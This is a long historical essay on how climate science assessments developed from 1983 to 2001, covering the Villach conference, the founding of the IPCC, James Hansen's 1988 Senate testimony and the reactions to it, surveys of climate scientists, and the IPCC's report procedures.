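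Members of the academy's board and sixteen outside experts received drafts, and most praised the synthesis as clear and balanced. One reviewer complained that the committee had missed a chance to calm the "generally extreme visions" of the press and Congress. Alvin Weinberg, a champion of nuclear power, complained that the whole report gave an impression of "let's cool it". Nicolas Nierenberg and his co-authors present these as opposite criticisms. The two men did give opposite advice, but both had read the underlying findings as reassuring. The archive contains neither the draft the reviewers saw nor the committee's response to them, so nobody can establish how much the criticisms changed the text.

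The minutes and letters cited in the reply contain no objection from a colleague, which one would need to show that William Nierenberg overrode the group. They record that the group as a whole agreed in March 1982, a year and a half before publication, that "talk about mitigation is premature". Perry wrote to Oreskes in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward over a member's explicit objection. He was recalling events twenty-four years later, but in November 1983 he had joked to William Nierenberg that everyone liked the report and there was "no interesting hate mail". Woodwell, the member most likely to want stronger advice, argued hard about forests but still endorsed the synthesis.

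The 2010 reply therefore makes the stronger case about whether the members consented. But their agreement does not show whether they were wise to put so much weight on the time available. A different group could have accepted every chapter and still led with the ocean delay, as Suomi had done four years earlier.

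## From the Villach conference to the founding of the IPCC, 1985 to 1988

In October 1985, scientists from 29 countries met at Villach, in the Austrian Alps, and urged governments to take greenhouse warming into account in their decisions. Two years earlier, the US National Academy of Sciences had called for no immediate change in energy policy. The conference differed from earlier reviews mainly in its advice. Its findings were close to theirs, although accounts of the period often credit it with creating the scientific consensus on warming. Within three years governments had set up the IPCC, with themselves as members, to carry out later assessments.

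### The conference and the assessment behind it

Two intergovernmental bodies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), sponsored the Villach conference together with the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies. The three had held a smaller meeting in the same town in 1980, led by the Swedish meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had served on Charney's panel the year before. Participants at the 1980 meeting thought the risk was serious enough to justify an international research programme, but too uncertain to justify a plan to control carbon dioxide. According to the International Science Council, the successor to ICSU, Bolin and other participants agreed on the train home that something bigger was needed, and Bolin wanted an analysis with a wider scope, more depth and more countries.

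Bolin was well placed to lead one. According to the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026), he began with the mathematics of atmospheric circulation, moved on to equations for computer weather forecasts, and took up the chemistry of carbon dioxide in the late 1950s. From 1968 to 1971 he chaired the organising committee of the Global Atmospheric Research Programme, through which the WMO and ICSU coordinated work on weather and climate. He got that post more because of his skill with people than his range as a scientist, and it helped that he came from a neutral country.

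Work on the new assessment began in Stockholm in 1982, with Bolin as lead editor and most of the money coming from UNEP. According to Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, the 89 people at the 1985 conference received the assessment's findings as their scientific summary. James Bruce, the Canadian official who chaired the conference, told Franz that participants spent one day on the science and that there was very little dissent.

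The conference statement opened with planning rather than temperature. Officials and engineers were designing dams, irrigation schemes, coastal defences and energy systems on the assumption that the past climate was a reliable guide to the future, and the participants wrote that this was "no longer a good assumption". Bruce had already met the problem at work, when an Alberta official asked him whether the province was wasting money by bailing out farms in places that might stay dry.

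The participants also wrote that government policies on energy conservation, fossil fuels and greenhouse gases could profoundly affect the rate and degree of warming. They asked the three sponsors to create a task force, arrange periodic assessments and, if necessary, begin considering a global convention.

### Gases other than carbon dioxide

Methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and industrial chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons also trap heat. Late in the work on Bolin's assessment, the climate scientist V. Ramanathan and his colleagues published a paper arguing that these gases together could matter as much as carbon dioxide. Bruce remembered this as "the biggest buzz of the conference".

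The finding brought the expected date of a large warming much closer. Bolin's team projected that carbon dioxide alone might double by about 2050 at the earliest, or only after 2100 on their lowest projection. With the other gases included, the heating could equal that from doubled carbon dioxide by about 2030.

The effect on the date is so large because warming rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration. If the other gases trap as much additional heat as carbon dioxide does, carbon dioxide has to supply only half the heating of a doubling, which takes a rise in its concentration by a factor of √2, or about 41 per cent. If they trap half as much, carbon dioxide has to supply two thirds, which takes a rise of about 59 per cent. Estimates at the time covered both cases. Bolin's team put the warming from the other gases at about half that from carbon dioxide, while the conference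 statement described those gases as already almost as important as carbon dioxide.

Jill Jäger, an environmental scientist who worked on the assessment, recalled that the participants realised significant change could come within 30 to 50 years, in their own lifetimes. But scientists had been publishing on these gases since 1975.

### Did Villach create the consensus?

According to the American Institute of Physics, by the end of the meeting the participants had formed the prototype of an international climate science community with "a firm consensus". Jäger and Tim O'Riordan made a similar claim in 1996. Franz tested the claim by comparing the 1985 conclusions with those of earlier reviews.

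| Review | Warming for a doubling | When | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | About 2030 if fuel use grew by 4 per cent a year (carbon dioxide only) | None; outside its question |
| Villach, 1980 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | No single date | Research; a plan to control carbon dioxide premature |
| *Changing Climate*, 1983 | 1.5 to 4.5°C, lower part more probable | About 2070 (carbon dioxide only) | Research; no immediate change in energy policy |
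| Villach, 1985 | 1.5 to 4.5°C | As early as 2030 (all greenhouse gases) | Take warming into account in policy; consider a convention |

Where the participants departed from Bolin's assessment, their background report, they were slightly more cautious about the science. They lowered the top of its range for sea-level rise from 165 to 140 centimetres and the top of its temperature range from 5.5 to 4.5°C, which left the temperature range the same as six years earlier. Bolin's team had attributed the warming already observed to greenhouse gases, but the conference said only that it was consistent with their effect. The participants nonetheless gave bolder policy advice than earlier groups had.

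Franz concludes that the policy conclusions had changed while the scientific findings hardly had. Her argument is convincing about the size of the warming but less so about its timing. Schelling's argument for waiting, that people could learn faster than the problem would develop, is weaker if there is much less time. But the other gases cannot fully explain the change in policy conclusions, because the academy committee had discussed them in 1983 and still recommended only research.

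Peter Liss, a chemical oceanographer who attended the 1980 meeting, also dates the agreement earlier. He told the International Science Council that this was when "the scientists convinced themselves that this was serious". The 1985 conference added biologists, engineers and government scientists who had not worked on climate before, and many of them were surprised by what they heard. Their agreement broadened the consensus, which goes some way toward meeting Miller's condition of social diversity. But the conference spent only one day on the science, so the newcomers can hardly have tested the findings themselves.

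### Why the advice changed

Franz attributes the new advice partly to the terms on which people attended. They came as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. UNEP and the WMO tended to choose government scientists or contractors, while ICSU mostly chose academics. The organisers asked everyone to set aside national policy and consider the problem globally. The academy's committee, by contrast, had been answering Congress and had to consider what the United States might do. The participants at Villach would not have to defend their recommendations before a legislature or carry them out.

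The sponsors also wanted policy advice. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian biologist who directed UNEP, encouraged a debate on the costs and benefits of "a radical shift away from fossil fuel consumption".

In March 1985 Tolba had a success when governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which UNEP had brokered. Two years earlier, *Changing Climate* had cited the ozone layer, along with whaling and acid rain, as evidence that even modest international agreements take decades. The convention made a climate treaty look more feasible.

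Thomas Malone made this change of mind public. In 1984 he had defended the academy's cautious position before Congress. At Villach he announced "a reversal of a position I held a year or so ago" and said he now thought it was time to begin framing a convention on greenhouse gases, climate change and energy. He cited the other gases and a growing recognition, reflected in the ozone agreement, that human activities could change the whole planet. Malone's statement is Franz's best evidence because he explained his reasons at the time, whereas much of her other evidence comes from interviews in 1997. Still, nobody can isolate the effect of the ozone agreement, because the sponsors, the participants and the estimated date had also changed.

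The participants were independent of national governments, but agencies that wanted a treaty had chosen them. Officials from the US Department of Energy, who had wanted a weaker statement, complained after returning home that the group was not representative enough to set the terms of international action. Their complaint was self-interested, but it was fair to ask who had chosen the authors.

The press ignored the conference, and its sponsors used the conference report mainly as an internal document. The report's conclusions reached a wider audience through the World Commission on Environment and Development, a United Nations body led by Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway. The passages on climate in the commission's 1987 report, *Our Common Future*, draw almost entirely on the Villach conclusions. Several people who knew the field credit Gordon Goodman, who had been at Villach, with drafting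 those passages.

### The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases

In July 1986 the three sponsors created the task force that the conference had asked for, the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. Each sponsor named two of the group's six members. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) lists them as Bolin, Goodman, Ken Hare, G. Golitsyn, M. Kassas and Syukuro Manabe, the climate modeller whose results Charney's panel had relied on.

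A close observer compared the six to private consultants working for the heads of the three organisations. They were not formally required to report to the sponsors' governing bodies or to national governments, and the officials who would have to design any climate policy knew little about their work. Bolin, who had been ambivalent about the group, later said that it had "no money and no muscle". It had no budget and no precise list of questions to answer.

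Goodman raised money from a private foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, for two workshops in the autumn of 1987, at Villach and at Bellagio in Italy. He organised them with Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, and George Woodwell, the ecologist who had argued about forests on the academy's committee. The participants started from the 1985 findings and asked how much change ecosystems and societies could tolerate. They proposed limiting warming to 0.1°C per decade, based mainly on how fast tree species can migrate, and sea-level rise to 20 to 50 millimetres per decade. To meet the temperature limit, the world might have to cut carbon dioxide emissions by as much as 66 per cent.

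Agrawala doubts that the evidence could support a single threshold for so many different ecosystems and economies. He adds that calling a rate of warming tolerable is a value judgement, which scientists are not specially qualified to make. Several participants told Franz that they had chosen targets deliberately, to give governments a yardstick. A target can serve that purpose even if its scientific basis is weak, but no government had asked for this one. Several overcommitted members of the Advisory Group also had little control over the workshops held in the group's name.

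Some people suspected the group of partisanship because it depended on private foundations and had links with outspoken environmentalists. According to the American Institute of Physics, its small size was a more basic weakness, because a handful of experts could not speak for all the disciplines and competing schools of thought involved in the study of climate change. Nobody formally abolished the group, but it last met in 1990, by which time the IPCC had drawn in most of the world's climate scientists.

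### Why governments chose an intergovernmental body

After Villach, Tolba wrote to the US secretary of state, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. Of all countries, the United States had the most experience of climate research and assessment, emitted the most greenhouse gases, and contributed the most money to the United Nations. US agencies discussed the letter in 1986 but could not agree on a reply.

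The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report as a basis for a convention because government officials had not prepared it. Agrawala suspects rivalry also played a part. The department was preparing its own assessment, had competed with the international assessment for some of the same scientists, and had tried to promote its work at Villach with limited success. The White House thought the evidence was inconclusive and any action was likely to be expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department supported the idea of a convention, but wanted governments to help settle the scientific disputes first.

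The agencies compromised by recommending an intergovernmental assessment. The Department of Energy would get official experts involved, the White House would gain time, and supporters of a convention would have an international process that might lead to one. The United States also wanted to limit Tolba's influence, because he had alienated some of its Latin American allies during the ozone negotiations. Joint sponsorship by the WMO and UNEP would keep him from running the climate issue alone. ICSU stayed out, partly because it was not an intergovernmental body and partly because its scientists wanted to keep research independent of governments.

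In May 1987 the WMO's congress asked for arrangements to study greenhouse gases further. About a week later, its Executive Council asked the secretary-general to work with UNEP to establish "an intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the magnitude, timing and potential impact of climate change. The United States had strongly influenced both resolutions. Other governments also had reason to agree, because any serious response would affect their energy supplies and land use.

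Bolin had a different argument for involving governments. In the mid-1980s Stephen Schneider, an American climate scientist, asked him whether another assessment would be worth the burden on the scientists who wrote it. According to *Origin and Design*, Bolin answered that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments that their own scientists and policymakers had no part in. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked. Bolin wanted policymakers to take part too, so inviting scientists from more countries would not have been enough.

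The WMO resolution came months before the Bellagio workshop and a year before the Toronto conference of June 1988, so a common account that traces the IPCC's origin to these meetings cannot be right. Oppenheimer, for example, wrote in 1989 that the workshop had provided a basis for the conference, which had in turn given impetus to the IPCC. Public alarm in the summer of 1988 may have increased interest in the new panel, but it came too late to explain the decision to create it.

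Agrawala also asks why governments did not negotiate a climate convention in 1985. He thinks the science was probably at least as strong as the ozone science behind the Vienna Convention, and that the difference was political. When negotiations on ozone and acid rain began, influential governments already wanted an agreement. No such group of governments existed for climate, where a serious response might mean restructuring the energy supply of most economies. If Agrawala is right, even complete agreement among scientists would not have produced a treaty that year.

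### The Toronto conference

While the WMO was setting up the new panel, Canada held an international conference on the atmosphere in Toronto from 27 to 30 June 1988. Heat and drought in the United States had made the weather front-page news, and so many journalists came that the organisers had to add press rooms. In their closing statement, the participants called the pollution of the atmosphere an uncontrolled experiment whose consequences "could be second only to a global nuclear war" (World Conference on The Changing Atmosphere, 1988).

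They asked the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 20 per cent from their 1988 level by 2005, as a first goal. Half of the reduction was to come from using energy more efficiently and half from changing its sources. In the same statement, they estimated that stabilising the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would require cutting emissions by more than 50 per cent.

Climate science therefore contributed little to the 20 per cent figure. Some people who were there told Franz that environmental groups had pushed the conference to adopt it. Others attributed it to the working group on energy, whose members calculated that efficiency and cleaner sources could each deliver a 10 per cent cut. A third explanation is that it was a compromise between the much deeper cut in the scientists' background work and some countries' wish to do almost nothing. Franz thinks the energy group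 and the campaigners both played a part.

The statement was also less careful about temperature than the one from Villach. It turned an estimate of climate sensitivity into a dated forecast, predicting a rise of 1.5 to 4.5°C "before the middle of the next century" if greenhouse gases continued to increase. This was hard to reconcile with another paragraph in the statement, which said that the full effects of emissions could take decades to appear.

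By Franz's figures, scientists were a minority at the meeting, although the American Institute of Physics describes it as dominated by scientific experts. The 341 delegates he lists were 73 physical scientists, 30 social scientists, 138 politicians, ambassadors, advisers and senior officials, 50 people from industry and the energy sector, and 50 environmental activists. The meeting was closer to a political gathering briefed by scientists than to an assessment. The target remained a benchmark for campaigners and some governments for years, although by 2005 emissions had risen by more than a third.

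The Toronto participants did not propose the IPCC. They asked governments to support its work, since the invitations had gone out in March.

### The first session and two readings of the design

Delegates from 30 countries attended the IPCC's first session in November 1988, according to Hughes's chapter *Governments* in De Pryck and Hulme's volume. They elected Bolin chairman and, on Tolba's suggestion, formed three working groups, on the science, the impacts and the possible responses. The United Kingdom chaired the first, the Soviet Union the second and the United States the third, an arrangement governments had negotiated beforehand.

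The IPCC's remit was wider than that of the Charney panel, which had addressed a single question. N. Sundararaman, a US scientist on loan to the WMO, had begun his career on a broad American assessment in the early 1970s and argued for the same approach. Malta then proposed at the United Nations that the panel also consider possible elements of a treaty, and the delegates gave this task to the group on responses. That group, under an American chairman, was a place for preliminary bargaining until formal negotiations began in 1991.

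The political scientist Peter Haas sees the design as an attempt by governments to regain control. In his view, a network of experts with recognised authority had pushed climate up the political agenda faster than governments liked, and an intergovernmental panel let them slow its rise. The American compromise supports this view, since the White House accepted the panel as a way to postpone action. Haas and David McCabe provide further support in their account of how the United States used its chairmanship to present its domestic efforts as effective and further action as not urgent.

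Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, also valued the panel's intergovernmental nature, but for a different reason. He told Agrawala that it was largely responsible for educating government officials about climate change, and that this made them more willing to negotiate. The Advisory Group could not have educated these officials because it had no regular contact with them.

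Haas mainly explains why governments wanted the panel, and Ripert describes its effect on the people who took part, so both can be right. The evidence about motives is stronger, because the American agencies' positions are well known. Ripert's claim rests on his own experience of the talks, and the Vienna Convention shows that governments can agree after small, informal assessments, at least when less of the economy is at stake. But if the White House hoped that an intergovernmental panel would postpone a convention for long, it miscalculated, because governments signed one less than four years after the panel's first session.

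## James Hansen's 1988 testimony and what other climate scientists thought

On 23 June 1988, four days before the Toronto conference opened, James Hansen told a US Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. His statement became the best-known individual warning about global warming. Many climate scientists objected to it, partly because newspapers had reported things he did not say, and partly because few scientists were ready to speak so definitely in public about the cause of the warming.

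Hansen directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies in New York, and his climate model had supplied the upper end of the Charney panel's estimate. He had also testified in June 1986 and November 1987, to much less effect. *Accommodating Climate Change Science* (Besel, 2013) argues that Hansen had since learned how to address non-scientists. The weather must have helped too. Drought had reached much of the farm belt, the Mississippi was at a record low, and according to Time magazine the temperature in Washington was 99°F (37°C), a record for the date.

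### What Hansen told the Senate

Hansen (1988) began *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* with the temperature record, which showed that the Earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental measurements began about a century earlier. The four warmest years had all been in the 1980s, and warming over the previous 25 years had been the fastest on record. He expected 1988 to be the warmest year yet, barring a "remarkable and improbable cooling".

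By 1988 the world was about 0.4°C warmer than its average for 1950 to 1980. Hansen put the probability of that much warming happening by chance at about 1 per cent, so he said with 99 per cent confidence that the trend was real. He recalled in *1988* (2021), a draft chapter of his memoirs, that the temperature of a single year typically differs from the 30-year average by 0.13°C, which is one standard deviation, so a warming of 0.4°C is about three standard deviations. If yearly temperatures follow a normal distribution, only about one year in a thousand would be that warm by chance, which makes 1 per cent a cautious figure.

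However, the calculation only compares the warming with random year-to-year variation. A natural change lasting several decades, in the sun or the oceans for example, would pass the same test, so Hansen needed a separate argument about the cause.

Hansen argued that the size and pattern of the warming matched what the greenhouse effect should produce. His group had run its model with three possible paths for greenhouse gases: continued growth (scenario A), an intermediate path (B), and drastic cuts that would end net growth by 2000 (C). The model's warming was about as large as the warming observed so far. The upper atmosphere was cooling while the surface warmed, which a brighter sun would not explain. Warming also seemed greater over land than over the open ocean, near the poles than in the tropics, and in winter than in summer. Hansen conceded that these signs were "at best just beginning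 to emerge", but he told the senators that, in his opinion, "the greenhouse effect has been detected, and it is changing our climate now". He had a "high degree of confidence" in this but gave no percentage.

He also estimated the effect on the probability of a hot summer, meaning one that would have ranked in the hottest third between 1950 and 1980. That probability was 33 per cent in the 1950 to 1980 period. His model raised it to between 55 and 70 per cent for Washington in the 1990s, and he put it at about 40 to 60 per cent in the late 1980s.

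Hansen's claim about the cause of the warming went furthest beyond what other scientists would say. On the morning of the hearing, Ichtiaque Rasool, chief scientist for earth sciences at NASA, told a meeting that "no respectable scientist" would say that the signal of human-made warming had already appeared. By his own account, Hansen replied that he knew a scientist who was about to say so, but didn't know whether that scientist was respectable.

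### The drought and the newspapers

Hansen told the committee that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect". The other witnesses, who included Manabe, Oppenheimer and Woodwell, agreed. But Hansen also said that the Southeast and Midwest tended to warm more than average in his model. He suggested that the Atlantic off the East Coast was warming more slowly than the land, which would raise the air pressure along the coast and draw warm air inland. He concluded that the greenhouse effect made heat waves and droughts more likely in those regions.

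The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page under the headline "Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate", and Hansen thought its report accurate. But he recalled most other newspapers and television programmes reporting that he had blamed the drought on the greenhouse effect. *The Record*, a New Jersey paper, said in its headline that pollution had raised the risk of drought, which was close to his view, but added below it "NASA expert blames 'greenhouse effect'".

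Reporters also misstated what Hansen was 99 per cent certain of. According to a 1988 news report reprinted by the Daily Herald, Hansen said there was only a 1 per cent chance that he was wrong to blame rising temperatures on man-made gases. Twenty years later, Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* reported that he was 99 per cent certain that pollution was causing droughts and heat waves as well. The journalist Andrew Revkin had covered the testimony for *Discover*, and the editor's note to Revkin (2008), in *Endless Summer*, correctly applies the figure to the rise in temperature.

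Stephen Schneider, the climate scientist who had questioned Bolin about the burden of another assessment, thought these reports had caused much of the hostility to Hansen. In *Global Warming*, his May 1989 testimony to a House subcommittee, he explained that many atmospheric scientists did not know exactly what Hansen had said and believed the press accounts. Even Schneider applied the 99 per cent figure to the claim that the greenhouse effect was causing the warming.

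In September 1988, during a National Academy of Sciences workshop on faults in the temperature record, Kevin Trenberth and his colleagues announced calculations suggesting that unusually cool water in the equatorial Pacific had diverted the jet stream, and with it the storms that would have brought rain to the United States. Headline writers presented this as a refutation of the greenhouse explanation for the drought. But Trenberth's group wrote in *Science* that the greenhouse effect might make droughts more likely, although one could not blame it for any particular drought. Hansen had said much the same, and Schneider called the dispute "an artificial debate".

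Jerome Namias, whom Hansen considered the country's most respected weather forecaster, was angry that Hansen had suggested a link between the Atlantic and heat inland. Hansen later admitted that Namias was partly right, because the model did not simulate changes in ocean currents and was too coarse to analyse a single region reliably. When ocean modelling improved, scientists found that the water off the East Coast had warmed more than average, so the suggestion was wrong.

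Hansen's 1988 statement shows a weakness of individual testimony. The study behind his model projections had passed peer review, but he wrote the spoken statement the night before and the morning of the hearing. He added the explanation about the Atlantic after asking a colleague during a coffee break. When an intermediary later asked him for a written clarification to read at an academy meeting, he refused, partly because he thought news of even a minor flaw might cast doubt on the rest of his testimony.

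### The scientific objections

Some critics doubted the temperature record because cities had grown up around many weather stations and warmed them. In January 1989 Patrick Michaels, a climatologist at the University of Virginia, suggested in the *Washington Post* that correcting for this effect might leave little or no global warming in the record.

Hansen's group had found that the world had warmed by about 0.8°C in a century, while the Climatic Research Unit in England had found about 0.6°C. Tom Karl, who had access to a large network of rural American stations, and Phil Jones found that Hansen's group had overestimated warming in the United States by about 0.3°C, and the English group by about 0.15°C. Schneider calculated that even if the global records were equally distorted, subtracting these errors would leave about 0.5°C of warming in both.

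A separate study found no warming trend in the contiguous United States. When Hansen and Karl compared the records, they found a small trend of 0.26°C per century, about half the global rate. The area covers only 1.5 per cent of the globe, so its trend can easily differ from the global average. Hansen's claim of record warmth held up against these objections, and by May 1989 the evidence suggested that 1988 had been the warmest year.

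The cause of the warming was harder to establish. Andrew Solow, a statistician at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, accepted that the world had warmed but questioned whether greenhouse gases were responsible. Hansen's grounds for ruling out the sun were rather weak, because satellites had measured its output for only about a decade. Schneider pointed out that most models implied at least 1°C of warming over the previous century, about twice what the corrected records showed, although the comparison depended on how each model treated the sun, volcanic dust and pollution.

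Schneider therefore thought it would take another decade, or possibly two, to establish that the greenhouse signal had appeared. He still shared Hansen's concern. He thought a warming of several degrees within 50 years was more likely than not, because the physics of greenhouse gases was well tested, whatever recent temperatures showed. He also favoured acting early, but called that a personal value judgement.

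In May 1989 Hansen attended a workshop in Amherst, Massachusetts, where his testimony was a main topic. Richard Kerr reported on the workshop for *Science* in "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Hansen later described the article as reporting unanimous criticism of his testimony. According to Kerr, the critics objected that Hansen left out the qualifications that such imprecise climate models required, but they did not think he was demonstrably wrong. One participant told Kerr that in a secret ballot "most people would say the greenhouse warming is probably there". Another was bothered that Hansen was telling Congress "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves".

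In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen used these remarks to argue that the dispute had been as much about reluctance to speak as about science. In his memoirs he adds that scientists who raise false alarms suffer for it when colleagues review their papers and grant applications, while those who say too little do not. The remarks, which Hansen selected, suggest that his colleagues were more worried in private than in public. However, "probably there" is weaker than a high degree of confidence, so a scientist could have voted yes in the secret ballot and still sincerely objected to the testimony.

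### The budget office's changes in 1989

Hansen testified again on 8 May 1989, to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Al Gore. Three days earlier the White House Office of Management and Budget had asked for changes to his written statement. Hansen (2024), in *Dry Gets Drier, Wet Gets Wetter, Storms Get Stronger*, gives their wording:

- The office added a paragraph, in the first person, calling the projected changes in drought, storms and temperature "estimates from evolving computer models" and not reliable predictions.
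- It added a sentence saying that scientists did not know the relative contributions of nature and human activity to the growth of greenhouse gases.
- Hansen had written that many policies for slowing the growth of carbon dioxide made good sense whether or not one worried about warming. The office changed this to say that any such policy *should* make good sense on those terms, which turned his observation into a condition for acting.

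The office's only concession was to exempt chlorofluorocarbons, which have no natural source, from the sentence about nature and human activity. Hansen faxed Gore and suggested that he ask about the added paragraph at the hearing. The *New York Times* ran the story on its front page that morning.

Hansen (1989) told Gore in *Climate Surprises* that he accepted official review of statements on policy but not changes to his science. He particularly disliked the words "not reliable", because he had tried to confine himself to conclusions that better models were unlikely to overturn. He granted that the sentence about natural and human contributions was scientifically correct, but said he would not have included it. He said scientists were already fairly sure that human emissions were causing the rise in carbon dioxide and methane.

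Gore accused the administration of being scared of the truth. Hansen interrupted to say, "We have to be careful to distinguish between truth and opinion." Another witness, Jerry Mahlman, who directed the laboratory where Manabe worked, had estimated a two-in-three chance that droughts would become more extensive in the middle of continents. Hansen thought it much more likely, but said this was only his opinion.

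Hansen had already said in his written statement that it did not necessarily represent NASA policy or a scientific consensus. Readers could therefore take it as the judgement of Hansen and his group, but it no longer was once the budget office had inserted its own words under his name.

### Surveys of climate scientists

Several organisations surveyed scientists in the following years. *Scientists' Agreement and Disagreement about Global Climate Change* (Stewart, Mumpower and Reagan-Cirincione, 1992) gives the most informative account. It reports an original survey and compares it with others.

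In November 1991 they posted a questionnaire on SCIENCEnet, a computer network with more than 4,000 subscribers, mainly ocean and atmospheric scientists. By the end of January they had 118 replies, 107 of them from the United States and Canada. Most respondents had doctorates, and 81 said much of their research dealt directly with climate change.

The questionnaire quoted the IPCC's 1990 projection that, without new controls on emissions, the world would warm by about 0.3°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C. On average, respondents thought there was a 59 per cent chance that the range would prove correct. About half gave a best estimate below the IPCC's, and 8 per cent gave a higher one.

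Stewart and colleagues then grouped 92 respondents by their answers about this projection. They set aside three people who had probably misread a question, which left three groups.

| Group | Members | Average probability that the IPCC range is right | Average best estimate (°C per decade) | Average width of own range (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical of the projection | 13 | 22% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
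| Emphasising uncertainty | 39 | 55% | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Close to the IPCC | 37 | 85% | 0.33 | 0.38 |

The sizes of the groups don't show how common each view was among climate scientists, because the respondents were self-selected. A follow-up suggested that fewer than one in ten of the subscribers who read the invitation had replied. The sorting method also divides people into however many groups the researcher specifies, even if their opinions vary smoothly. But the groups also differed on questions that Stewart and colleagues had not used to form them. The sceptics tended to disagree that there was "little doubt among scientists" that temperatures would rise, while the group closest to the IPCC tended to agree. Scientists' impressions of the consensus evidently depended on their own opinions, so those impressions are a poor measure of it.

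When asked whose opinion on the warming rate they would most respect, respondents named Hansen 14 times. Only Manabe and Schneider were named more often, with 15 mentions each. Half of Hansen's mentions came from the group closest to the IPCC and only one from the sceptics. He was hardly an outcast by then, although the 118 respondents named 119 different people, and no one had a large following.

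Stewart and colleagues also combined 43 questions from five surveys taken between 1989 and 1991. For each question they calculated the share of respondents who chose the most popular answer, adjusted for the number of options. Agreement averaged 79 per cent on what countries should do and 72 per cent on basic principles and past trends. It was lowest, at 58 per cent, on whether current evidence showed that human-caused warming was under way, the subject of Hansen's boldest claim. This figure measures how far respondents agreed with one another, not the share who agreed with Hansen.

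One of the five surveys suggests that many climate scientists did not share Hansen's confidence that greenhouse gases had caused the observed warming. S. Fred Singer, a critic of the greenhouse warnings, and Jay Winston sent questionnaires to 102 contributors and reviewers of the IPCC's 1990 report, and about a third replied. They tended to agree with the report's statement that observations did not yet allow scientists to attribute even a large part of the warming to greenhouse gases.

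Survey results depended heavily on how questions were worded. In a 1990 newsletter survey, which offered only yes or no, 81 per cent said that the world had warmed over the past century. In a Gallup survey the next year, which also offered "don't know", the figure was 60 per cent. Sponsors could also choose which results to emphasise. Greenpeace added the 13 per cent who had answered "probably" to the 32 per cent who had answered "possibly", and announced that almost half of climate scientists thought a runaway greenhouse effect possible. Another 47 per cent had answered "probably not".

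Three quarters of the SCIENCEnet respondents rejected the idea that uncertainty justified delaying policy action, but nobody had asked them which measures they wanted or at what cost. Stewart and colleagues warned that this might be "empty agreement" that would disappear once respondents knew the details.

### What later evidence showed

The warming continued, and most climate scientists came to agree with Hansen that greenhouse gases were causing it. MIT Technology Review estimates that this took about eight years. Hansen was right about the cause, but that does not show that the evidence available in 1988 justified his degree of confidence. Schneider had asked for another decade or two of data, and the additional years of data helped rule out explanations that the 1988 record could not.

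The same magazine credits Hansen with 25 years of accurate predictions, which is fair for the direction of change but overstates how well he predicted the amount. Greenhouse gases most closely followed his scenario B, but the world warmed more slowly than his model had projected for that scenario. The model was quite sensitive, projecting 4.2°C of eventual warming if carbon dioxide doubled, and he had assumed that methane and chlorofluorocarbons would increase more than they did.

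### Political effects

The testimony made far more people aware of the subject. Besel cites polls, collected by Weart, in which the share of Americans who had heard or read about the greenhouse effect rose from 38 per cent in 1981 to 79 per cent in 1989. The polls cannot show how much of the increase was due to Hansen, because they were taken eight years apart and the drought would have attracted attention anyway.

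Within weeks of the 1988 hearing, members of Congress had sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide. George H. W. Bush, then running for president, promised to use the "White House effect" against the greenhouse effect. His administration at first resisted a climate treaty, but days after the hearing of May 1989, the *New York Times* reported that the United States would now seek one. Hansen gives much of the credit to Gore, who used the alteration of the testimony to put pressure on Bush, but says he doesn't know exactly what happened behind the scenes. Nathaniel Rich, in *Losing Earth*, attributes the change to discussions between Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, and William Reilly, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency. If Hansen is right, Bush changed his position because of a scandal about censorship, since reporters had largely ignored the science in Hansen's 1989 testimony.

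Hansen testified a year too late to influence the decision to create the IPCC. He also did not persuade most of his colleagues that the cause of the warming was settled, and surveys taken up to three years later still found them divided.

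## The first three IPCC reports, 1990 to 2001

In 1990 the IPCC's scientists wrote that the warming of the previous century might be largely natural, but in 2001 they wrote that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Government delegates agreed on the wording both times. The claim that colleagues had criticised Hansen for making was now the position of an intergovernmental body. The evidence had improved, and the IPCC had developed rules for judging it.

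### Making an IPCC report

The IPCC does no research of its own. *Analysing the IPCC as Actors, Activities and Forms of Authority* divides it into five units: the panel of member governments, an elected bureau that leads the scientific work, technical support units, a secretariat and the authors, who are volunteers. Governments take part in every stage except the writing. Under the procedures that the IPCC (2013) still uses, a report goes through these steps:

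1. *Scoping.* Governments, observer organisations and bureau members nominate experts for a meeting that drafts an outline. The governments then decide whether to prepare the report, and agree its scope and budget.
2. *Choice of authors.* Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates. The bureau of the relevant working group selects from these lists and may add other experts known for their publications. It has to aim for a range of views, regions and experience, and a balance of men and women.
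3. *First draft.* The lead authors assess the literature. Where experts disagree and each view has significant support, the authors should set out the views and the arguments for them.
4. *Expert review.* Outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment on the draft.
5. *Government and expert review.* Governments and experts have at least eight weeks to comment on a revised draft.
6. *Final draft.* The authors revise the chapters again, and governments comment on the short Summary for Policymakers.
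7. *Approval.* Delegates meet the authors and agree the summary line by line.

Delegates "accept" the chapters, which means that they consider the material comprehensive, objective and balanced without having discussed each line. The full report is therefore more its authors' own work than the summary is.

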